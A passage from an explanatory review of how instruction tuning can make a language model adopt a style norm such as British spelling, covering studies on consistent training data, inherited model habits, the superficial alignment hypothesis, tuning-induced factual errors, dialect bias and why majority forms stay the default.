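British spelling lies somewhere between a format and a body of content. In the simplified calculation above, a model that starts at 24% needs about 230 choice points to reach 95%. If practice on one word helped every other word equally, fewer than 60 answers with four choice points each would be enough. If it helped no other word, each of the 1,813 pairs in Nayeem and Rafiei's word list would need its own 230 choice points, or more than 100,000 such answers in all. The real number must depend on how much practice on one word helps with others, which none of these experiments measured.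 For comparison, the Polish study used 23,532 training examples.

### Why consistent answers help

LIMA's answers were uniform by design, but its tests did not isolate the effect of uniformity. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate it in *SCAR*. They divide an answer's style into two parts. Linguistic form covers sentence structure, punctuation, layout, tone and connecting words. Instructional surprisal is how unexpected the content is, given the request. For example, when asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 reliably suggests merge sort or quicksort, while people sometimes suggest an unusual one such as Stooge sort. Instructional surprisal goes well beyond what a style norm usually covers.

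Researchers took requests from LIMA and prepared several sets of answers: the original human ones, model rewrites that kept their meaning, and answers a model wrote from scratch. They tuned Llama 3 8B on each set and used a larger Llama 3 model to compare the tuned models' answers with GPT-4's.

| Source of the answers | Spread in vocabulary | Spread in surprisal | Helpfulness / correctness | Win rate |
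|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.49 | 1.53 | 3.86 / 4.14 | 1.93% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 18.43 | 1.52 | 3.79 / 4.00 | 3.64% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 16.06 | 0.64 | 3.91 / 4.16 | 5.67% |
| Written by Llama 2 13B | 14.22 | 0.38 | 3.29 / 3.48 | 6.22% |

The spreads are standard deviations, so lower numbers mean more uniform answers. The win rate rises as the spread falls, even in the last row, where the training answers were less helpful and less correct. Uniformity did not make up for errors in programming, where the small Llama 2 model's answers were often wrong and training on them gave no better results than training on human answers.

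The pattern fits the idea that consistency helps, but the judge was itself a chat model and may have favoured answers that read like a chat model's. The sets differ in how predictable their answers are as well as in how much the answers vary.

Li and colleagues then built a ranker, SCAR, to pick consistent examples from a mixed collection. It gives each request x and answer y a score R(x, y). During training, it compares pairs of answers to the same request, where yᵃ is the one from the more consistent source:

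L = Σ max(0, α − R(x, yᵃ) + R(x, yᵇ))

The scorer is trained to rank answers that a model wrote from scratch above rewritten ones, and rewritten ones above human ones. A pair counts only if both answers pass a threshold for helpfulness and correctness. If the required margin α is 1 and the answers score 2.0 and 1.5, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the scores apart until they differ by at least 1. The developer then keeps the highest-scoring examples.

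The OLMo 7B model won 3.86% of comparisons after tuning on a full collection of 320,000 examples. It won 5.64% after tuning on the 5,000 examples ranked highest by SCAR, a selection method, and 4.08% with the top 2,500, less than 1% of the collection. A coding model also did slightly better with 2,500 selected examples than with all 13,000. When a single model had written the whole collection, SCAR's advantage over other selection methods shrank to between one and three percentage points in most cases.

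SCAR scores each example separately by how closely it resembles a chat model's output, so the examples it selects are consistent with each other. It would probably favour answers that contain a chat model's stock phrases, so without changes it is unsuitable for a developer who wants to remove them. A word list would be a simpler and more accurate filter for spelling.

### People or models as the source of examples

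Human answers vary because many people write them, and writing a uniform set takes a lot of work. Zhou and colleagues called writing their own laborious and hard to scale up. Model-generated answers are uniform and take little work to produce. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairing human-written requests with model-generated answers gave better results than generating both.

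Having people rewrite the answers, as the Polish study did, should suit a single norm better, because the annotator can leave everything else alone. Li and colleagues did not test this. The only rewriting in their comparison was done by a model, and it changed the linguistic form of the whole answer.

Generated answers also contain the writing habits of the model that produced them. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of five chat models had written a text. Accuracy was 97.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. It was still 73.1% when every word was masked, leaving only layout such as bold text and bullet points. Typical phrases included "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

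The researchers then tested whether tuning passes these habits on. They tuned two different base models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on the same ChatGPT conversations, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also tuned two copies of one base model, Qwen 2.5, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time. The classifier's accuracy thus depended much more on the source of the answers than on the base model.

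The inherited habits include sentence structure. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that models trained on another model's output keep some of its typical sequences of parts of speech. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found similar patterns even after format markers that might have revealed the source were removed. So a developer who deletes every "Certainly!" from a generated set will probably still pass on less obvious habits. Paraphrasing may not help much either, since classifiers could still identify the original model for 91.4% of texts that another model had paraphrased.

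A model tuned on another model's answers copies that model's style only partly. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) tuned three models on answers to 52,000 ordinary requests, pairing generating and learning models in six combinations. Average answer length more than doubled in some combinations, while two readability measures changed by only about 8%. Some traits moved away from the generating model's level. The traits of the training data do not fully predict the tuned model's behaviour, so a developer has to measure it directly.

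Shimabucoro and colleagues also used inheritance deliberately, generating several answers to each request and keeping the one with the most of a desired trait. This increased length by up to 116% and vocabulary diversity by up to 43%. The same method should work for British spelling if a model sometimes uses it unprompted or on request. It would work badly for a rare Polish notation, because the candidates may not include a correct answer.

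### Building a set for one norm

None of these studies was designed to find the smallest set of examples that makes one spelling or phrasing norm the default, so the following advice is mostly inferred from their results.

The requests should cover the kinds of writing in which the model has to follow the norm. LIMA's trouble with structured answers and long conversations suggests that a model trained on a thousand good examples can still do poorly on types of writing they leave out, and that adding a few examples of the missing type may fix this. For British spelling, the set might include letters, recipes, technical explanations and multi-turn conversations. The answers should also include many of the affected words, because a thousand answers that repeat "colour" and "centre" teach the model little about how to spell "manoeuvre". *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found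 that beyond a certain point, further examples tend to repeat earlier ones or add noise, and can make the model worse.

Examples with long requests and short answers are inefficient for instruction tuning. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared simple measures of data quality and found that the best predictor of usefulness was the proportion of each example taken up by the answer. For a style norm, the number of places where the answers could either follow or break the norm is probably more relevant.

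The set also needs counterexamples, where the norm should not apply. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky et al., 2024) tested this with 100 pieces of feedback, such as "answer specific Python coding questions with code alone". It used three kinds of request: those where the feedback applied, unrelated ones, and near misses, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular. Tuning only on requests where the feedback applied gave a score of 0.470 for following it and 0.269 for unwanted changes elsewhere. Adding unrelated requests and near misses, paired with the model's original answers, halved the unwanted changes to 0.133 but also lowered the score for following the feedback to 0.367. Combining preference training on the relevant requests with ordinary tuning on the others raised that score to 0.563, with unwanted changes at 0.150.

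For British spelling, the near misses would include requests for American English and the exceptions in the annotators' guidance, such as American quotations and program code. Context explains the American spelling in these cases, but not an accidental "color" in an ordinary answer. The developer should therefore search every answer for stray American spellings, including the answers in any general collection mixed in with the new examples.

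Harada and colleagues found that training worked best on text with low perplexity, meaning text that the base model could already predict well. A training set for a minority form has to be unpredictable at the choice points, because otherwise the model would learn nothing from it. But the rest of each answer can stay close to what the model would write anyway, which is another reason to rewrite only the words that the norm covers.

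A developer can then determine how many examples are needed by training on 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples and plotting the compliance rate at choice points, with separate curves for words that did and did not appear in training. If the curve for the unseen words is still rising at 3,000, the set is too small or covers too few words.

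## What does a change of style leave unchanged, and what can it damage?

Instruction tuning can change how a model writes without changing most of its knowledge or many of the associations it learned in pretraining. But depending on the examples and the training method, the tuning can also lead to more factual errors and less varied answers.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known statement of the idea that tuning changes only style is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues named in their LIMA experiment. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, which in LIMA meant instruction tuning, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". That is, the pretraining text contains many ways of writing, and tuning selects the one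 that suits an assistant.

LIMA's success with a small training set fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because a few examples might also be enough to teach a model something other than style.

Other researchers have defended the hypothesis on different grounds, which Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) separate into three readings in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. The first is that a few examples are enough, as with LIMA. The second is that training a few parameters is enough, because LoRA can adapt a model by training less than 1% as many parameters as the model contains. The third is that a prompt is enough, because Lin and colleagues could make untuned base models follow instructions with a carefully written one.

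Success with a prompt supports the hypothesis more strongly than success with LoRA. When a prompt works, the model must already have had the ability, unless the prompt itself supplied the missing knowledge. LoRA's added matrices may have stored something new, since even 65,536 numbers have room for some facts.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the three readings on one scale by asking how much information a model needs before it can do a task well. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score:

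C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P a program that can use those weights. The program's length includes everything except those weights and standard software libraries, so prompts, training examples and added weights all count. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would require a very long program without the model require only a short one with it.

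A program of this kind might contain a prompt, a LoRA adapter, or a set of examples that it tunes the model on before answering. The researchers compressed prompts and examples using the model's own predictions, so a token the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. "Colours" takes about 2 bits where the model gives it a probability of 24%, and a rare notation with a probability of 1% takes about 6.6. By this measure, each example of a rare form carries more information than one of a common form.

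The experiments used three base models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. Before adaptation, they solved 2.6% to 29.6% of school mathematics problems in a test set. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the largest model solved 72.2%. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo model's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Prompts worked best for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length ones and trained weights for the longest.

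The programs relied on mathematical ability that the models had gained in pretraining. With random weights, no program brought the smaller Olmo model above 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. But reaching a model's best score could take far more information than reaching a good one. The smaller Olmo model needed about 5 million bits for its best mathematics score and 25 million for its best score on following instructions that can be checked automatically. SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, for mathematics. In versions that the developers had already post-trained, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little further difference, perhaps partly because the post-training data included training examples for both tests.

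This helps answer an objection from Raghavendra and colleagues, who call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. They point out that reasoning keeps improving well beyond the first few examples, and that post-training can make a model much better at using new knowledge to answer questions that combine several facts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the claim must specify a target score. A short program may be enough to bring a model to 72%, but a much higher score may require far more information.

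Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) raise another objection in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They count knowledge as superficial if a model can use it after only its output layer is trained, and they found that such training was not enough for mathematical reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the method and found that it gave neither short programs nor accurate answers. They see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to adaptations that the output layer can achieve.

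The new definition sets no threshold for "short", and all the measured lengths are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist. The definition also replaces a claim about what a model learns from tuning with a claim about how much information the tuning takes. A 545-byte program that more than doubles a model's accuracy contains very little information, but it changes more than the style of the answers. The results make it plausible that a style norm needs little information, but they don't show that adding the norm would leave everything else unchanged.

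Style and accuracy can also be hard to separate. Chen and colleagues describe a base model that answered directly and was sometimes wrong. When they added only the superficial part of tuning, the model opened with words such as "To find", worked through the problem in steps and gave correct answers more consistently. A norm of short answers without visible working could therefore make a model worse at mathematics, though there is no obvious way a spelling norm could.

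### Well-written answers with wrong facts

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether open models could match ChatGPT after being tuned on its answers, as many developers hoped. It used base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of training text. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the tuned models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger base model helped, while adding more ChatGPT answers did not.

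One tuned model explained a machine-learning method with an overview and a list of differences, much as ChatGPT did, but the explanation was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues think the confident, well-organised style led the crowd workers to miss such errors. Models tuned more narrowly, on 6,000 ChatGPT-generated questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia, came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Tuning can therefore improve factual answers if the examples target them, but a broad collection of well-written answers may improve only the writing.

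Current base models contain far more knowledge than those of 2023, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest. But people who compare answers can still miss a loss of accuracy when the style is good.

A new style can add errors as well as hide them. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on LIMA's examples, many of which have long, thorough answers. The tuned model wrote long, detailed answers even on subjects where it had few facts to draw on. It often began with correct facts and then added made-up ones to fill out the answer. When the researchers used GPT-4 to shorten the training answers and trained the model on those instead, its answers had less depth but scored higher for factuality and helpfulness. Training a model to write longer or more detailed answers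 is therefore riskier than training it to change its spelling, because longer or more detailed answers require additional facts.

The training method mattered too. Using Lin and colleagues' token comparison, Ghosh and colleagues found that LoRA mainly changed the beginnings of sentences, while full tuning changed words throughout. GPT-4 rated a model trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more factual and useful than one fully tuned on 326,000. Human experts traced 87% of 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases in fully tuned models' answers to training examples about similar concepts, compared with 13.9% of 500 such phrases from LoRA models. For example, when asked to name the largest and shortest words in English, a fully tuned model borrowed material from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

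This does not prove that LoRA is safer in general. Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, for both methods, so full tuning may have moved the models further from their starting points. The results also do not show that LoRA can teach only the openings of sentences. In a general collection, the base model can probably predict most words in the middle of a sentence, so there is little to learn there, but a set built to teach British spelling has many unexpected words there.

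Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model can cause further errors. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) varied the share of such facts in the training examples and tested the models on questions they had to answer from memory. The models learned the new facts much more slowly than examples consistent with their existing knowledge. As the models learned the new facts, their tendency to give false answers rose linearly.

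*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two later studies of why this happens. Sun and colleagues found that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. This fits the borrowed phrases that Ghosh and colleagues observed. Kang and colleagues report that a tuned model handles unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar questions in its training examples. If those responses were confident, the model will probably answer confidently too, whether or not it knows the facts.

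It also helps to make the training examples from the model's own correct answers, changing only the words that the norm covers, because the examples then contain facts the model can already produce. Answers from specialist websites add new facts along with the new style. Stopping training early should limit the damage, because the model learns new facts late, but it may then follow the norm for a rare form less often than desired.

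### Less varied answers

Training a model on a new default style makes its answers more alike. Some of this is intended, since a model trained to always write "colours" should no longer write "colors". But the training loss covers every token of the answer, so tuning can also narrow the range of examples, arguments and openings the model uses.

Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor at the start of an answer dropped from 12 to 1.2, which shows how large this effect can be. If a model chooses among 12 equally likely first tokens, two answers to the same request will begin with the same token about 8% of the time. If the branching factor is 1.2 and the model has only two options, one has a probability of about 96%, and two answers will begin with the same token about 92% of the time.

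The branching factor counts tokens, so it does not measure variety of ideas directly. Two answers may use different words for the same idea, or begin alike and reach different conclusions. To check whether a new style has reduced the variety of ideas, a developer could sample ten answers to each test request before and after tuning and compare their examples and conclusions.

The uniform training sets that worked well in Li and colleagues' experiments may make this problem worse, because they were uniform in content as well as in form. A developer who wants consistent spelling and varied ideas could collect answers from many writers and standardise only the spelling.

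### Associations that remain after the wording changes

Pretraining also teaches a model to associate groups of people with certain traits and occupations. Post-training can change what the model writes about a group named in the prompt without changing these associations elsewhere. The most influential evidence comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in August 2024 under another title.

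Hofmann and colleagues compared how models judge speakers of African American English and of standard American English. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, and unpaired tweets in both varieties. They placed each tweet in a prompt such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives as the next word. They never mentioned race in these prompts, but in a separate test they referred to African Americans directly.

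The five adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly to African Americans when they were named explicitly were all favourable, including "intelligent" and "brilliant", while the five it linked most strongly to African American English were all unfavourable, including "suspicious" and "ignorant". Across the models tested, the conviction rate in invented court cases was 68.7% when the defendant's statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

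Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They scored the adjectives each model associated with African Americans and with African American English from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When African Americans were named, the average rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The average for the dialect did not change significantly, at −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5. More favourable wording therefore did not indicate more favourable associations. But the comparison does not isolate instruction tuning, because GPT-3.5 had also been through reinforcement learning.

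In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the stages by training their own versions of Llama 3 8B. Preference training on the base model raised the probability of personality traits after dialect text, relative to standard text, by about 19% on average. When instruction tuning on 100,000 examples came first, the change was only about 5%. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning made the associations harder to change. The overall pattern stayed much the same under every preference-training method they tried. Unlike Hofmann's models, Llama 3 linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits to the dialect, and neutral traits to standard English.

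A more direct test is to tune a model on the judgements themselves. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rate tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They then used LoRA to train it to give each tweet in African American English the ratings it had given the matching tweet in standard English. When the tuned model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the dialects shrank for six traits, but when it rated both versions side by side, the gap shrank for four and grew for eight.

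More recent models do not always show the contrast between direct and indirect questions. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-5 Mini's association between dialect writers and a lack of education was 1.0 when the prompt contained dialect text and 0.98 when it only stated that a person writes in dialect. When the models made decisions about people, 52 comparisons showed a significant difference between naming a dialect and showing it, and naming it led to more bias in 88% of those. This is probably because developers train models to be careful about race and gender but pay less attention to dialect.

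Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On fill-in-the-blank sentences, the models refused 8.7% of requests to link an Indian caste with a negative description and 1.0% of requests to link one with a positive description. When they answered, they almost always chose the stereotyped group. On questions about who should receive authority or resources, 98% of the answers that were not refusals followed the stereotype. The results therefore do not support the abstract's statement that models counter stereotypes when asked directly, at least as a general rule.

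Probability tests of this kind can also overstate prejudice. Abdullah and Orji (2026) studied ten open models in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* and found that African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both made negative adjectives more probable. The effects were small, and only modestly larger than the effects of trivial changes such as replacing "likes red" with "likes blue". Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable, which looks more like an effect of unfamiliar text than a stereotype. But unfamiliarity is probably not the whole explanation, because in the German experiments dialect text produced a stronger bias than standard German with random errors, for every trait except friendliness.

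None of these studies trained a model on a style norm and then measured its associations, but they show that a model trained on a norm such as gender-inclusive Polish needs a separate test for its assumptions about people. The model could use inclusive forms wherever it has a choice and still make every surgeon it invents a man. A developer could check this by asking for stories about surgeons, nurses and engineers before and after tuning and counting the men and women in each role.

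## Why do the commonest forms in the training text remain the default?

When nobody specifies a style, a model usually writes the form that was most common in its training text. Ordinary tuning data rarely changes this, because the same form is most common there too. Nayeem and Rafiei traced one such form, American English, from pretraining text to the model's answers, comparing it with British English.

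### Measuring a regional default

Their list of 1,813 pairs contains 1,538 spelling pairs, such as "color" and "colour", and 275 vocabulary pairs, such as "elevator" and "lift". For each pair, they count both forms in a collection of text and calculate the percentage that are American. If "color" occurs 75 times and "colour" 25 times, the American share is 75%.

Simple counts misclassify some words, because Americans also use "lift" as a verb, and "program" and "organize" can be correct in British English. These errors go in both directions and probably affect the vocabulary pairs more than the spelling pairs.

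A word list also misses differences in phrasing, such as "on the weekend" (American) and "at the weekend" (British). To capture these, Nayeem and Rafiei built a regional alignment score called DiAlign. It splits a text into every sequence of two to five words and drops those that contain names or consist only of words like "of" and "the". It then looks up how frequent each remaining sequence is in American books (f_A) and British books (f_B), using Google's collection. Each sequence provides this much evidence:

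e = log₂(f_A / f_B) × |f_A − f_B| / (f_A + f_B)

Positive values indicate American English and negative values indicate British English. Sequences that contain a word from the list get 1.5 times the weight. The American score is the American share of the total evidence, with all values taken as absolute.

Suppose a text has only two usable sequences, neither of which contains a listed word. One is three times as common in American books and adds 1.58 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79 to the American side. The other is twice as common in British books and adds 1 × 0.33 ≈ 0.33 to the British side. The text scores 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.33) ≈ 70%, which is above the 50% threshold, so it counts as American.

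The accuracy of about 93% comes from a test on 750 HuffPost and 750 BBC passages. The two outlets differ in subject matter as well as in their English, so the score may be less accurate on other kinds of text.

### From pretraining text to predictions

American forms were the majority in all six pretraining collections that Nayeem and Rafiei examined. The figures below are averages over the word pairs.

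| Collection | Type of text | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | Unpublished novels | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| C4 | Web pages | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| RefinedWeb | Web pages | 77.3% | 68.4% |
| RedPajama (sample) | Mixed | 76.0% | 66.1% |
| Dolma (sample) | Mixed | 77.3% | 67.8% |

The 21 post-training datasets contain 28.9 million occurrences of the listed words, and 76.17% of them are American. The share ranges from 65.29% in Databricks Dolly to 89.72% in WizardLM Evol-Instruct. Even LIMA's hand-picked set is 78.78% American.

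These percentages count every occurrence, so frequent words weigh more. The table instead averages over word pairs. By that measure, the American share of spellings in the post-training datasets is 88.55%, higher than in any of the six pretraining collections.

Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, also handle American and British English differently. GPT-4o's tokeniser uses an average of 2.65 tokens for an American spelling and 2.77 for the British one. For pairs in which the two varieties use different words, the averages are 2.21 and 2.57. StableLM 2 comes from a British developer, but its tokeniser splits every word on the list as GPT-4's does. Developers often reuse tokenisers, and ordinary instruction tuning doesn't change them.

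Token counts do not fully explain the preference for American forms. Nayeem and Rafiei compared sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", using only spelling pairs that gave both sentences the same number of tokens. For each sentence, they averaged −log p over the tokens, where p is the model's probability for each token. The British sentence had the higher average, meaning it was less probable, in every pair for all five base models and their five post-trained versions.

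The gap grew after post-training in all five families, but by different amounts. It went from 0.189 to 0.264 per token in Llama 3.1, from 0.210 to 0.400 in StableLM 2 and from 0.213 to 0.234 in Ministral 3. In a six-token sentence, a gap of 0.189 per token adds up to 1.13 in log-odds, so a model choosing between just the two spellings would pick the British one about 24% of the time. A gap of 0.264 would lower that to 17%.

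This comparison does not isolate the cause of the wider gap, and Nayeem and Rafiei did not tune any models themselves. The gap may be wider partly because tuned models are more certain, as the branching-factor results showed. If post-training multiplied all of Llama's log-odds by 1.4, the gap would grow by the observed amount even if the training examples contained no American spelling. To isolate the cause, a researcher would have to tune two copies of one base model on the same answers, using American spelling for one and British spelling for the other. The test sentences are also artificial, and a model may be more likely to write "colour" in the middle of a British letter.

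### What models write

Nayeem and Rafiei then gave ten models 300 encyclopedic and 300 conversational questions, first with a neutral prompt and then with a request for British English. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of answers that DiAlign classed as American.

| Model | Encyclopedic, neutral | Encyclopedic, British requested | Conversational, neutral | Conversational, British requested |
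|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 45.3% | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.0% | 51.0% | 75.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7% | 42.3% | 73.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 47.3% | 69.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 41.7% | 73.3% | 40.5% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.0% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 67.0% |

The models have similar defaults, but they differ a lot in how much they change when asked. StableLM 2 hardly changes, perhaps because such a small model is poor at following instructions.

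These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may behave differently. *P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) provides newer measurements for a similar case, Portuguese, where Brazilian text is far more common online than European text. The researchers wrote 74 conversations that avoid regional forms and had Gemini 3 Flash score models' answers from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European). Gemini's scores agreed well with those of two language experts.

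Without instructions, Qwen3-8B scored 10.4 and the newer Qwen3.5-27B scored 44.5. Gemma 3 12B scored 23.4 and Gemma 4 31B scored 49.2. Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.7, although it was judging its own answers. When asked for European Portuguese, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 93.3 and 99.8, so they could write the minority variety almost perfectly but did not use it consistently by default. A score near 50 may also mean that a model mixes the two varieties, which would satisfy few readers in either country.

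### How ordinary tuning data reinforces the majority

Suppose a base model writes the British form at 24% of choice points, and a developer tunes it on chat data in which 16% of the forms are British, about the share in the chat data that Nayeem and Rafiei examined. By the log-odds calculation above, training lowers the probability of the British form, on average, until it reaches 16%. This happens even if the developer has no preference for American English. If the model always outputs its most probable token, the British form disappears.

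Data generated by other models may add to the effect. Alpaca and UltraChat, which contain model-written answers, are 85% and 84% American, compared with 70% for the FLAN collection of recast exercises. But OpenOrca also contains model-written answers and is only 72% American, so the source of the answers does not explain all the differences.

Mixing a small set of British English answers into a large general collection barely changes the overall share of British forms. The UltraChat dataset contains about 2.44 million occurrences of the listed words, 15.8% of them British. Adding 1,000 answers with four British forms each raises that share only to 15.9%, so a developer would do better to convert the general collection too.

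### Does one form suppress its competitor?

English speakers say "She donated the books to the library" but avoid "She donated the library the books", although few have been told that the second is wrong. Some linguists explain this by statistical preemption, in which hearing the usual form where the other would have worked equally well makes people less willing to use the other. If language models learn the same way, every "colors" in the training text is also evidence against "colours".

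Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested this by further training GPT-2, a base model with 124 million parameters. They chose ten verbs that moderately favour one of the two sentence patterns and ten control verbs. For each condition, they trained the model on 5,000 sentences, once with each of five random seeds.

They measured surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a word, so unlikely words have high surprisal. The gap below is the unusual pattern's average surprisal per word minus the usual pattern's. A larger gap means the model favors the usual pattern more strongly.

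| Condition | Change to the training sentences | Gap before, in bits | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Usual pattern three times as frequent | 0.94 | +0.73 |
| Attenuated | Both patterns equally frequent | 0.91 | −0.43 |
| Reverse | Unusual pattern three times as frequent | 0.93 | −0.29 |
| Control verbs | Balanced sentences | 0.96 | +0.03 |

Tripling the usual pattern had about two and a half times as much effect as tripling the unusual one. The log-odds calculation does not predict this, because it assigns the larger change to the form the model gives a lower probability. Even after the reverse training, the model preferred the usual pattern by about 0.64 bits per word.

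Guo and colleagues see the asymmetry as support for preemption, but they acknowledge that it could have another explanation. The usual pattern was already more common in the pretraining text, so the amplified training may have reinforced an existing tendency that the reverse training had to overcome. Either way, developers will find the majority form easier to strengthen than to weaken.

However, the experiment is too small to establish a general rule. GPT-2 has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, and the test covered only ten verbs and one kind of grammatical choice. Guo and colleagues also measured the preference, without further training, in 14 base models of up to 70 billion parameters. For verbs that strongly favour one pattern, the gap was 1.53 bits in the smallest GPT-2 and 2.69 bits in the largest Llama 2. Larger models therefore predict the usual pattern more strongly,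 but they would not necessarily be harder to retrain. They may even need fewer examples to learn a new norm.

### A training method that favours expected words

Some training methods deliberately learn less from words that the model finds unlikely. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, give each token in the example answer a weight m, based on a frozen copy of the model from before tuning:

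L = −Σ mⱼ log P(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

PriFT-prob weights each token by the probability that the frozen copy gives it. PriFT-mass adds up the probabilities of that token and all other tokens no more probable than it. If the total is at least 0.5, the token gets full weight; otherwise it gets none.

The idea is that a model has to change more to fit an unlikely word, which may damage what it already knows. Results on coding and mathematics tests support this. After ordinary tuning on programming examples, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on one coding test fell from 82.93% to 68.29%, but with PriFT-mass it fell only to 78.66%. On five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.54% after ordinary tuning and 40.67% after PriFT-mass.

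Wang and colleagues did not test style norms, so we can only infer the effect on a rare form. Suppose the frozen copy gives "colours" a probability of 24% and "colors" 76%. PriFT-prob would reduce the push from each "colours" to about a quarter of its usual size, and the model would need roughly 960 choice points instead of 230 to raise "colours" to 95%. For a form that starts at 1%, it would need more than 26,000 instead of about 265. PriFT-mass would exclude "colours" because its total of 0.24 is below 0.5.

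Stray American spellings would also do more harm. Suppose the examples contain "colours" at 90% of choice points and "colors" at the other 10%. Under PriFT-prob, the loss is lowest when the model writes "colours" only 74% of the time:

(0.9 × 0.24) / (0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.76) ≈ 0.74

The problem would be worst the first time the model has to choose between British and other forms in an answer, because once "colours" is in the text, the model may give later British forms more weight.

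Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PriFT-prob can suppress important words that start with a low probability, and they leave such tasks to future research. A developer could try giving full weight to the words covered by the norm and using PriFT's weights for everything else. That might protect the model's other abilities while it learns the rare form.

### Tuning towards a regional variety

Attempts to tune models towards a minority variety have had mixed results. In the test by Ferreira and colleagues, Gervásio-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned for European Portuguese, scored 12.7 without instructions, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.6. AMALIA, another model for European Portuguese, scored 91.2.

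AMALIA's developers changed much more than the example answers. They reworked the last phase of pretraining of an existing model, EuroLLM-9B, and added 5.8 billion tokens from the Portuguese Web Archive, leaving out pages from Brazilian web addresses (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026, *AMALIA Technical Report*). Datasets entirely in Portuguese made up about 17% of the text for supervised tuning, and preference training followed.

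On their version of the test, which asked explicitly for European Portuguese, EuroLLM-9B scored 70.5. The new model scored 91.3 after supervised tuning and 95.9 after preference training. Most of the gain came before preference training, but the scores do not separate the effect of the extra pretraining from that of the supervised tuning.

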